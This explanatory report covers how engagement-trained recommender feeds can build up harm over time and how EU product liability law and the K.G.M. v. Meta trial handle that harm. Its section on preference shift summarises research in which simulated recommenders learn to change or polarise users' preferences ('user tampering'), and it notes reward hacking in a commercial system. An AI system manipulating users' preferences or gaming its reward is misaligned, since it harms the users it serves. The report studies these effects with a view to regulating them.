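# Governing recommender systems whose effects build up over time: the legal and regulatory difficulties

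## How recommenders learn from users, and what product law assumes

A recommender system is software that uses predictions learned from data to select and order the items each user of an online service sees. On social media, it mostly arranges posts and short videos into a feed, such as the "For You" pages of TikTok and X. The technique goes back to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which suggested things that people with similar tastes had liked. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how recommenders now also choose content for music and film services, news sites and online shops. They are useful partly because they need no query, so they can show people news they would not have known to search for.

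Recommender systems keep learning after people start using them. They use people's responses to today's feed to choose tomorrow's, which then affects what people do next. Engineers call this a feedback loop. It may cause cumulative harm, meaning harm from repeated or prolonged exposure that no single item would have caused. One video about dieting will do little to most teenagers, but forty a day for a year may harm them, even if every video is lawful and mild.

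How often this happens is disputed. Stray and colleagues called the evidence on adolescent well-being mixed, and noted that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from the effects of what users themselves create, watch and share. Courts, legislators and regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States still have to decide who is responsible for such harm and who should prevent it. Much of the law they start from was developed for manufactured goods.

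### From candidate videos to retraining

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app or swipes down the feed, the phone sends a request to the platform's servers. The software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one for that user, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. The app shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

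Companies build this funnel in different ways. Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) describes several layers of ranking on Instagram, each with fewer candidates and more compute-intensive calculations than the last. In the notes to its published feed code, X (2026) lists two sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. X first released this code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

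The score itself is a weighted sum of predictions. For each post, X's ranking model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a share, a pause to read, a block and a report. The software then computes

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. The choice of weights matters a good deal. Suppose a like counts 1 and a share counts 10. A video with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.3, while one with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.5 and goes first, although fewer people will like it. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, business goals determine the weights, and its income from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions depends on how much people use the app.

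Most of the predicted actions are engagement signals, meaning behaviour that a platform takes as a sign of interest, such as watch time, likes, shares or returning to the app. Explicit feedback is what users say they want, through surveys, topic choices or a "not interested" button. A formula can combine both. X, for example, includes use of that button among the fifteen actions it predicts.

The best-known change of signal came around 2011–2012, when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and session length. Clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, and watch time was a better sign that a video had delivered what it promised. Other platforms converged on similar signals. Behavioural data are plentiful and record what people do rather than what they say in surveys, but they do not show whether people are later glad they did it. Stray and colleagues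 list non-behavioural feedback among the field's open problems.

Every reaction then goes into a log. In a feed that plays videos automatically, a swipe after two seconds is also a reaction, so almost every video yields data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in a system built at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok. One stream of data records what users did. Another records the features, meaning the information the system held about the user and the item at the time of the request. A program joins the two into training examples. After deployment, machines keep training the model on new examples as they arrive and send the changed parameters to the live system at intervals of minutes.

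Meta has also sped up its model updates. In 2021–2022 an update took about three to six hours to reach users, according to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025). By 2023 the company had cut this to 10 to 30 minutes, and since 2024 the fastest updates have taken about a minute. Engineers also make changes themselves, in addition to the automatic updates. Instagram alone runs more than 1,000 models, and its teams carry out more than ten launches a week.

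### The profile, the model and the user

When people say that a feed has changed, they may mean a change in the user's profile, the model, or the user's own interests. The profile is the record of one person's past behaviour, usually compressed into a list of numbers. The model is the set of learned parameters, shared by all users, that turns a profile and a video into predictions.

When someone watches three videos about marathon training, their profile changes, and they may get more of them at the next refresh even though the model is the same. If millions of people watch running videos during a big race, retraining changes the model, and even people who watched none may find some in their feeds. The person who watched the marathon videos may also take up running, a change outside the software. In practice, profile and model overlap, since systems such as ByteDance's store numbers for each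 user inside the model and train them along with it.

The log records users' clicks without distinguishing the reasons for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photographs. Their records are identical, but an article on federal politics will probably please only Alice.

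In a field experiment on the Chinese platform, the recommender system changed but, in the researchers' interpretation, users' tastes did not. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of short celebrity videos that told people to go to bed, for a random tenth of its users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and part of the rise lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that these users already liked celebrity entertainment, and that the system began recommending more of it once their response to the videos revealed this. Users also played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, so it is hard to rule out that the users changed too.

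### How 5% of a feed can become 90%

A small calculation shows what the loop can do without any change in the user. Suppose a topic makes up 5% of a feed and holds this user's attention slightly better than everything else, at 30 seconds a video against 25. Suppose also that each round of learning gives the topic a share of the next feed in proportion to the watch time it earned in the last one. The topic's odds (its share divided by the share of everything else) then grow by a factor of 30/25, or 1.2, in every round:

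odds after n rounds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.2ⁿ

share after n rounds = odds / (1 + odds)

| Rounds of learning | Topic's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 7 | 16% |
| 14 | 40% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 28 | 90% |

The topic passes half the feed in the 17th round, and each round adds less than five percentage points. Growth takes longer with a weaker advantage. With a factor of 1.05, the topic reaches 90% after about 105 rounds, or three and a half months if a round takes a day.

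The arithmetic is the same whatever the videos contain. A moderator who checks each video against the platform's rules can pass them all, and an engineer who compares consecutive feeds will see little difference. The ranking step may not detect the build-up either. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a post gets the same score whether the rest of the batch is varied or all on one subject. A later step lowers the scores of repeated authors, which brings in more authors but not necessarily more topics.

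Real feeds are much more complicated than this example. People tire of topics, which shrinks a topic's advantage or turns it into a disadvantage, and the supply of items on a topic runs out. Platforms weigh many signals besides watch time, choose the highest-scoring items instead of dividing the feed proportionally, and deliberately add variety and untried items. Any of these can stop the growth well short of 90%, and some could speed it up. The example also assumes that the user likes the topic 20% better than the rest from the first day to the last.

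### Preference shift

What people want changes, and a feed may be part of the reason. A change caused by the system's own recommendations is called a preference shift. Under some goals, a recommender can raise its score by causing such a shift.

Suppose a user would watch comedy clips for 10 minutes a day. The same user would watch true-crime videos for only 8 minutes on the first day, but each day of watching would deepen their interest and add 0.2 minutes to the next day's total. Over 30 days, comedy would bring 300 minutes of viewing and true crime 327. A system trained to maximize each day's minutes will serve comedy, but training it to maximize the month's total will lead it to serve true crime, which the user liked less at first, and this can happen without any engineer intending it.

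Researchers worked out the theory mainly between 2019 and 2022, using simulated users. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguished a user's interest from the model's estimate of it. Their simulated user saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. A click moved the user's interest in an item slightly, and not clicking moved it equally far the other way. The researchers ran five recommendation methods for 5,000 steps. Under every method except random choice, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The method that always served the items in which the user's interest was changing fastest produced the most long-run engagement and the most drift.

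Better prediction did not protect users from drift in this simulation. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused the second-fastest drift, because it kept recommending what the user already liked most and so reinforced it. Continual exploration and a steady supply of new items slowed the drift. But adding a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge sped it up, because the random choices turned up items that shifted the user's interest more.

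Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe the incentive in its most general form. A system trained to predict clicks accurately can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. In their small tests, systems trained by ordinary methods did not act on the incentive to change users. That changed when the researchers added an outer layer of training that repeatedly copied the best-performing versions of the system, even though the stated goal stayed the same. Because the researchers had built drift into their toy news feed, the experiment examines how training methods increase drift and can't establish how much occurs in real life.

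Much of this work centres on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a standard algorithm of this type consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early political recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. They called this user tampering.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a recommender may benefit more from some preferences than others, because more content satisfies them or because they bring stronger engagement. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A system that aimed only at immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so a shorter horizon weakens the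 incentive to shift preferences but does not prevent the shift.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to measure the shift. They compare a user's preferences under a given recommender with those the same user would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for natural change. They then estimate how much that less influenced self would have valued the user's choices. By this measure, the reinforcement learning system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one. They added that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

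In all four studies, the simulated users' interests change because the researchers wrote a rule that changes them. The results establish that an incentive can exist and that common methods can act on it, but not how large it is on a real platform. People may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting and consume less to limit the drift.

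Commercial systems have since come closer to the ones in the theory. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, put a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning into its two apps. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it handled a quarter of all requests and raised time spent in the apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) identifies a weakness in the first version, "potential reward hacking", in which a system raises the measured score without achieving what the score stands for.

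*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest now ranks items partly by the chance that a user will save an item and come back to it. The paper calls reinforcement learning for outcomes that arrive days later "highly challenging" and notes that many methods still favour immediate clicks and saves. A later Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), explains that it combines several signals because none alone captures long-term value to the user. Long-run engagement is thus a real engineering aim, but it is hardly universal, unlike in the simulations.

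Evidence about users has advanced less. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) sets out a method for tracking how a topic's share of recommendations changes over successive periods of a user's activity. This measures drift in the feed. Finding out whether the user's tastes have changed with it requires evidence from trials on real users.

### Four assumptions of older product law

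Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injury it causes. The older form of this law suits products like kettles and cars. It assumes that the product is a fixed object, that it is released at a particular moment, that an expert can find the defect in it, and that the victim can trace the injury to a particular event.

A kettle kept as evidence is still the product that burned someone. A feed has no comparable fixed state, because the model behind it may have changed several times within the hour. The model may also have combined parts from different versions. Meta found that many recommendation models can run for about half an hour with some parts updated and others old, without worse predictions.

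The moment of release matters because older law judges a product by its condition at that time. The European Community's directive of 1985, for example, excused producers who could show that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered circulation. With a learning feed, the behaviour at issue may come from data that users generated long after launch. A company can treat each update as a new release and test it. For its riskier updates, Meta checks the model for tens of minutes, then runs it on a tenth of its servers for another 15 minutes before updating the rest. These tests are too short to reveal harm that takes months to build up.

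Product law also assumes a defect. Instagram's engineers count a model as stable while its predictions stay within the expected range of accuracy. In the example of the topic that grows from 5% to 90%, the predictions could be right at every step, and the model would still count as stable. Any fault would lie in the system's goal and in its interaction with a particular person over time, so there may be no faulty part for an expert to remove and test.

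The injury may result from thousands of exposures rather than a single event, spread over years in which the user also went to school, slept badly, quarrelled with friends and used other apps. Preference shift makes causation even harder to establish. If the feed helped to form the tastes it then served, the user's own choices are part of the cause, and a company can point to each choice as something the user wanted.

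In liability cases, the main difficulty is proof. Claimants have to reconstruct old feeds from logs that the company holds and argue that a different design would have led to a better outcome. They can more easily challenge choices that persist through every update, such as endless scrolling or the engagement goal, than find fault with any one model.

Platform duties, which require companies to assess and reduce risks before anyone sues, do not depend on an injured claimant and can last as long as the service does. But by the time a regulator reads a risk assessment, the system it describes will have changed, and a rule about individual items does not cover their cumulative effect. Even a well-intended safety measure can become training data, as the bedtime videos did, so a duty to act does little unless companies must also measure what happens in the following weeks.

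Auditors face the same difficulty with time. An auditor who inspects one ranking on one day would pass the feed in the 5% to 90% example on almost any day. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism of research on fairness to sellers and creators, most of which judged a single ranking or added up several. Such tests miss how early exposure brings an item clicks, which raise its later rankings. To audit a loop, an auditor has to follow the same accounts for weeks and know which models were live at the time. Some of the necessary records already exist for other reasons. Liu and colleagues, for example, saved a daily snapshot of their training system so that it could recover from a crash.

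## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive and software that keeps changing

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. They remove much of the advantage that the old rules gave to makers of products that change after release. The two large open questions are whether a social media feed is a product and whether the rules reach feeds that launched years ago. No court has applied the new rules yet, so for now the answers depend on the wording of the law.

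### The 1985 rules and their defences

The older law is *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985), which each member state turned into national law. It makes producers liable for damage caused by defects in their products, even if they took every care. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given factors such as its presentation, its likely uses and when the producer put it into circulation.

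If a company launched a video feed in the EU in 2019, a court applying the 1985 rules would ask what safety people could expect of the feed then, before it had learned from most of its current users. The company could also use the later-defect defence. If the feed began sending runs of dieting videos to anxious teenagers only in 2027, because of what other teenagers had watched in 2026, the defect probably did not exist at launch.

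A claimant might answer that the defect lay in the original decision to reward watch time. The company could then raise the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at launch. Researchers had barely begun to simulate feedback loops in 2019, so the company would have a fair case. Member states could abolish the development-risk defence, but not the later-defect defence.

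The definition of a product was another obstacle. It mentions electricity but not software, and whether it covered software was long disputed (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The right to compensation also ended ten years after the producer put the product into circulation, with no exception for illnesses that develop slowly. For the 2019 feed, the right would end in 2029.

### Control after release

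The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. It also covers products supplied free of charge, so a feed funded by advertising is not exempt just because it is free. The recitals in the pre-publication text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), say that software is treated the same whether it is stored on a phone or runs in the cloud. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles but do not bind them.

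The main change concerns control, which a manufacturer keeps for as long as it can supply updates. It cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose later if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The recitals list machine-learning algorithms as one source of such defects. A company that runs a feed on its own servers never gives up control, so this defence is practically unavailable for feeds.

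Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The revised Product Liability Directive states that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A company therefore cannot easily excuse harmful behaviour its feed has learned as an accident.

### A claim after three years of daily use

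Suppose Mara, a 16-year-old in Germany, installs the app in January 2027 and uses it every day until December 2029. By then, dieting videos fill most of her feed. In February 2030 a doctor diagnoses her with an eating disorder, and she sues. Assume for now that the feed is a product and that the 2024 rules apply to it.

Mara has to prove damage that the directive covers. This includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which according to the recitals means certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. An eating disorder should qualify, but wasted evenings or a new taste for dieting videos would not, so a preference shift supports a claim only if it leads to illness. Mara can claim material losses such as medical costs, while compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

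Mara then has to prove that the feed was defective, but it is unclear which version counts. Where the manufacturer keeps control after release, courts judge the product as of the moment it left that control. This feed never left the company's control, and the directive sets no date for such a case. The most natural reading is that the company is responsible for every version Mara used between January 2027 and December 2029. She would still have to identify what was unsafe, and the lack of any limit on runs of dieting videos would be a good candidate if it lasted all three years.

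It is hard to say how much safety people are entitled to expect of a feed. The test concerns the public at large rather than Mara herself. The company can argue that everyone knows feeds are made to hold attention, and that most users come to no harm. It can add that a better product or a later update does not in itself make the earlier version defective. If it introduces a limit on dieting videos in 2030, for example, that would not by itself prove that the 2028 version was defective.

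Mara can reply that courts must consider foreseeable use, including the predictable behaviour of children, and the specific needs of the product's intended users. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so the company cannot rely on a screen-time reminder alone. The public may know that feeds are absorbing, but it can hardly foresee that a particular teenager's feed will narrow to dieting. Mara's argument seems stronger, because people can only adjust their expectations to dangers they know about. A court would still have to decide how much narrowing makes a feed defective, and the directive provides no measure for this.

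The company holds most of the evidence. Once Mara has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, for instance with medical records, screenshots and published research, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material. That could include records of what the feed showed her and the results of internal experiments. The company may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

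If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the feed was defective. But the company must disclose only evidence at its disposal, so the presumption may not help her if the company overwrote the 2027 models years ago during routine updates. She could still benefit from a presumption of defect if EU or national law required the feed to have logging tools and it lacked them, because the European Parliament and Council count that as a breach of safety rules. Claimants may argue that a breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms, leads to the same presumption, but it is unclear whether the DSA's duties to reduce risk are product safety rules.

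Causation is probably the hardest step. Mara has to link her illness to the defect, not just to the app. If the defect is the lack of a limit on dieting videos, she must show that she would probably have stayed well, or been less ill, if the same app had limited them.

Two presumptions can help Mara. The first is that the defect caused the damage, and it applies when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Courts are to judge this mainly from similar cases, so the first claimants will get little help from it, though later ones may get more. The second applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. Mara then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her illness, is likely. In the recitals, the lawmakers give machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that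 a claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

Under the second presumption, Mara does not have to explain the model's inner workings. She still needs some evidence that feeds of this kind cause eating disorders to meet the "likely" standard. Stray and colleagues found the research on adolescents mixed, so much would depend on the company's own experiments. The company can rebut any of the presumptions, for example by showing that Mara's symptoms began before she installed the app.

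The acts of third parties, such as the people who made the videos, do not reduce the company's liability. But a court may reduce Mara's compensation if she was partly at fault. The company might argue that she searched for dieting videos and ignored the "not interested" button. She would reply that the feed helped to create her interest, and that behaviour the company could predict and profited from is a poor example of fault.

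The development-risk defence survives in a narrower form. The company must prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible could not have revealed the defect. According to the recitals, the relevant time is the whole period of the manufacturer's control, but the article also mentions the moment of release, so the company could dispute the timing. A company that tests its feed on millions of people will find it difficult to show that nobody could have discovered the effect. However, if Mara stresses how hard the harm is to prove, she helps the company argue that it was impossible to discover. Her lawyers would have to keep the two tests separate, because one concerns a claimant's difficulties and the other concerns the limits of science.

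### Product, service or information

The company may first argue that the feed is not a product. Under its recitals, the directive should not apply to "services as such", and the company can say it provides entertainment, much as a broadcaster does. One chapter of the academic volume *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* discusses software under the heading of service liability "through the back door".

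Mara can point out that the lawmakers expressly included software that companies supply as a service. If that argument fails, she can argue that the ranking service is a component of the app. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The app on her phone is software, and it has nothing to show on its main page without the ranking service. On this view, the company is liable for the ranking as part of the app, just as the maker of a navigation system is liable for the traffic data it supplies.

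The exclusion of information is more troublesome. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and liability does not cover the content of media files. This is in line with a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

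A platform can argue that its videos are like the horseradish column, and that a ranked list of videos is only more information. It can also say that the videos themselves caused the harm, since cooking videos shown in the same order would not have harmed Mara. She can answer that her complaint is about the software that chose thousands of videos for her, not about any particular video, and the lawmakers recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". They also brought the supply of traffic data within the directive, although traffic data is information too. The exclusion of information appears only in a recital, while the definition of a product includes software without any such limit.

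The argument about selection is strongest in cases of cumulative harm. If a user copies a dangerous stunt from a single video, a platform can much more easily blame the content.

### When retraining makes a new product

Even if a feed is a product, this one launched in 2019, and the 1985 rules still govern products launched before 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the start of the new rules from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", closing a one-day gap between the two laws.

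Mara could argue that her copy of the app is a separate product, first supplied to her in January 2027, just as each kettle has its own date of sale. She could cite the 1985 directive, which counts its ten-year limit from the release of "the actual product which caused the damage". The company would answer that the ranking software never left its servers and has been in service since 2019.

Her other route is to argue that the product was substantially modified. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and an update or the continuous learning of an AI system can count as such a modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing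 hazard or raises the risk.

Routine retraining will often not count as a substantial modification, because the company expected the model to learn and the feed still predicts what people will watch, as it did in 2019. But the feed is compared with the original product rather than with last week's version, so many small changes could add up. Mara would then have to say when the feed became a new product, which is hard if it changed slightly every few minutes. A deliberate change of goal, like YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, would give her a date and a much stronger case. Awkwardly, the more kinds of change a company foresees in its first risk assessment, the fewer count as substantial.

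The outcome decides which law applies and when the right to compensation expires:

| Date that a court might use | Law that applies | Ten-year period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the feed in 2019 | 1985 rules | 2029, before Mara's diagnosis |
| Installation in January 2027 | 2024 rules | January 2037 |
| Substantial modification in June 2028 | 2024 rules, for the modified feed | June 2038 |

Within the ten years, Mara has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The company would say that this period began in February 2030, when she received her diagnosis. If the first good evidence of a defect appeared in March 2031, she could argue that it began then and ends in March 2034. National rules on suspending the period still apply.

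The directive extends the ten-year limit to 25 years for people who could not sue in time because their injury was latent. Mara does not need the extension because she has her diagnosis by 2030. It might help someone who learns only from a fracture in her thirties that her teenage eating disorder weakened her bones. Both periods start on the same date, so for an app installed in January 2027, the 25 years end in January 2052.

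### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Much also depends on where a user lives. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by about August 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had turned the directive into national law, twelve other states had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Germany has since finished, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it in the official gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky found that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

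The delays matter because a directive binds states, so individuals cannot rely on it directly against a private company. In a country that has not yet passed a new law, courts will have to apply the old one, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

The new national laws should be nearly identical, since states may depart from the directive only where it permits them to. One permitted difference is whether to allow the development-risk defence. Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Reed Smith noticed that the Finnish and Swedish proposals would ease the burden of proof at a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and thought courts might have to decide whether the directive allows this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group, the European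 Justice Forum, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims outside product liability. It covered harm caused by someone's fault, which is close to what American courts call negligence. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

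The disclosure rule would probably not have helped Mara, because social media feeds are not on the EU's list of high-risk AI uses. The presumption might have helped her, particularly if a court rejected her product claim because it considered the feed a service or mere information. Without the presumption, she would have to prove both fault and causation under ordinary German law.

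## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: proving harm from years of use

A Los Angeles jury has already decided a claim much like Mara's. On 25 March 2026 it found that Meta and Google had negligently designed or operated Instagram and YouTube and had harmed a woman who had used both since childhood. It awarded her $6 million. She sued under the initials K.G.M., and reports of the trial also call her Kaley.

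Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). She sued in 2023, while still a minor, and was 20 by the time of the verdict. The Washington Times (2026) reported her testimony that content recommendations, beauty filters and push notifications had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers also blamed infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click.

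She had also sued Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Snap settled on 20 January 2026 and TikTok a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). The terms of both settlements are secret.

Her case was a bellwether, a test case tried early to show how juries respond to a large group of similar claims. Claims Journal reported in *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) that the four companies faced more than 3,000 complaints from users and their families by July.

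### A claim about design

Section 230, a US statute, bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of other people's content, so blaming particular videos was risky. Kaley's lawyers blamed the platforms' design instead. The jury instruction, quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, limited liability to harm from features or activities that were part of the platforms' design or operation.

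This approach suits claims of cumulative harm, because the claimant does not have to identify a harmful video among the thousands she watched. The constantly changing feed is also less of a problem, because infinite scroll worked in much the same way on each visit.

Meta argued that Kaley used Instagram because she liked what she saw. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, addressed this argument in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to trial. She reasoned that Kaley's reason for starting might be relevant, but that there was also evidence that Instagram's features had affected her continued use and contributed to her injury. Kaley therefore did not have to prove that her preferences had shifted. She could accept that she liked the content and still argue that the design made it hard to stop.

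One of the plaintiffs' experts, the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke, described something close to a feedback loop. She said in a deposition, quoted in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), that a certain type of video draws people in, but "very quickly the medium will overtake the significance of the content itself", and they end up watching videos they never planned to watch. The testimony from Kaley that Kuhl cited before trial was about simpler things: infinite scroll on Instagram, autoplay on YouTube, and endless scrolling on TikTok that made her lose sleep.

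### Negligence and product liability

Kaley had also brought product liability claims, but the court decided that social media platforms are not products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. The jury therefore considered only negligence and negligent failure to warn.

Unlike strict product liability, negligence requires the claimant to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. That is usually harder, but negligence has an advantage when a feed keeps changing. A company's conduct can continue for years, so jurors do not have to choose one version of the feed or decide when it was released, which would largely remove Mara's difficulty over which version counts.

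Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees similar federal cases in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, took a different approach in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). She considered whether each challenged function was more like a physical object or like ideas and expression, and declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product. Parental controls, age checks and appearance filters could count as products. But she held that Section 230 barred product design claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote engagement, the features at the centre of Kaley's case. The federal claimants could still argue that the companies had failed to warn them.

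Engineers learn more precisely what they may have to change when a court rules on each feature separately. But a court that examines features one by one could miss that their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a girl who opens an app six times a day for 10 minutes each time spends 60 minutes on it. If notifications raise the number of visits to nine, she spends 90 minutes. If autoplay instead extends each of the six visits to 15 minutes, she also spends 90. With both features she spends 135 minutes, which is an increase of 75 minutes rather than the 60 she would get by adding the separate effects.

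Meta asked Kuhl to divide Kaley's claim in this way, with separate rulings on 20 injuries, features or warnings. She refused, because California procedure allows such rulings only if they dispose of an entire claim. She added that harm from one feature is not a separate claim from harm caused by another feature of the same platform. Earlier rulings had excluded some features from the case, but the jury could consider the rest together.

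### Whether social media can cause this kind of harm

Kaley had to prove both general causation, meaning that the platforms can cause the kind of harm she alleged, and specific causation, meaning that they harmed her. If 20 in 100 teenagers would develop depression without a certain app and 30 in 100 would with it, the app can cause depression, but 20 of the 30 who become ill would have become ill anyway. A claimant needs evidence about her own life to show that she is one of the other ten, or that the app made an existing illness worse.

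Kuhl allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify, according to Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. Her task was to exclude clearly unreliable methods, not to resolve the scientific dispute. She relied on a 2024 California appeal about diesel exhaust and cancer, in which the judges held that experts do not need a published study that reaches exactly their conclusion. Otherwise, the first victims of a new hazard would lose their cases only because researchers had not yet published such a study.

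The experts drew on a large body of research. Gary Goldfield reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill factors, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal, including its strength, its consistency and whether the exposure came first. He also cited a brain-imaging study by Maza and colleagues (2023), in which young people who frequently checked social media went on to show stronger responses to social rewards, unlike those who checked it less.

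The defence attacked the quality of this research. Many of the studies were short or measured use and mental health at the same time, so they could not show which came first, and some relied on people's own estimates of their use. Another expert, Drew Cingel, cited Thorisdottir's 2020 study of Icelandic adolescents, which cautioned that the link might not be causal and that the effects might be too small to matter clinically. The defence also pointed out that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, recognises social media addiction.

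The companies' best scientific authority was a 2024 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Goldfield had read the report and disagreed with its methods and conclusions. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot went further and saw a scientific consensus that social media harms mental health. Her view is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' report, or with the mixed evidence that Stray and colleagues had described two years earlier.

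Still, a finding about the whole population does not rule out serious harm to some people. If 5% of teenagers lose 10 points on a well-being scale and the other 95% gain half a point each, the average falls by only 0.025 points. Kaley's side needed to show only that platforms can harm some young users, and Lembke accepted that others may benefit. The calculation shows how both sides could be right, but it is not evidence that such a group exists.

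The evidence about design had a more serious gap. The defence asked Bagot whether she knew of any study that had shown people the same content with different features. She could not name one, and said that content and features are intertwined. Kuhl reasoned that if studies find harm regardless of what people watched, the cause is probably something common to all the content, such as the design. This reasoning was enough to let Bagot testify, but it is scientifically weak. Those studies measure the effect of the platforms with their usual mix of videos, and the videos may still cause much of the harm. Platforms could directly test the effect of a feature such as autoplay by switching it off for a random group of users.

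### Whether the platforms harmed Kaley

In California, a company is liable for negligence only if its negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause, but negligence is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

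The companies tried to show that Kaley would have suffered the same harm without their platforms. Daily Journal described a defence built on her early childhood, including alleged abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was 3, and her fear for a sister with an eating disorder. The defence added that social media had come up only occasionally in her treatment and that no clinician had diagnosed her with an addiction. Her use of several platforms gave the defence another possible explanation for the harm.

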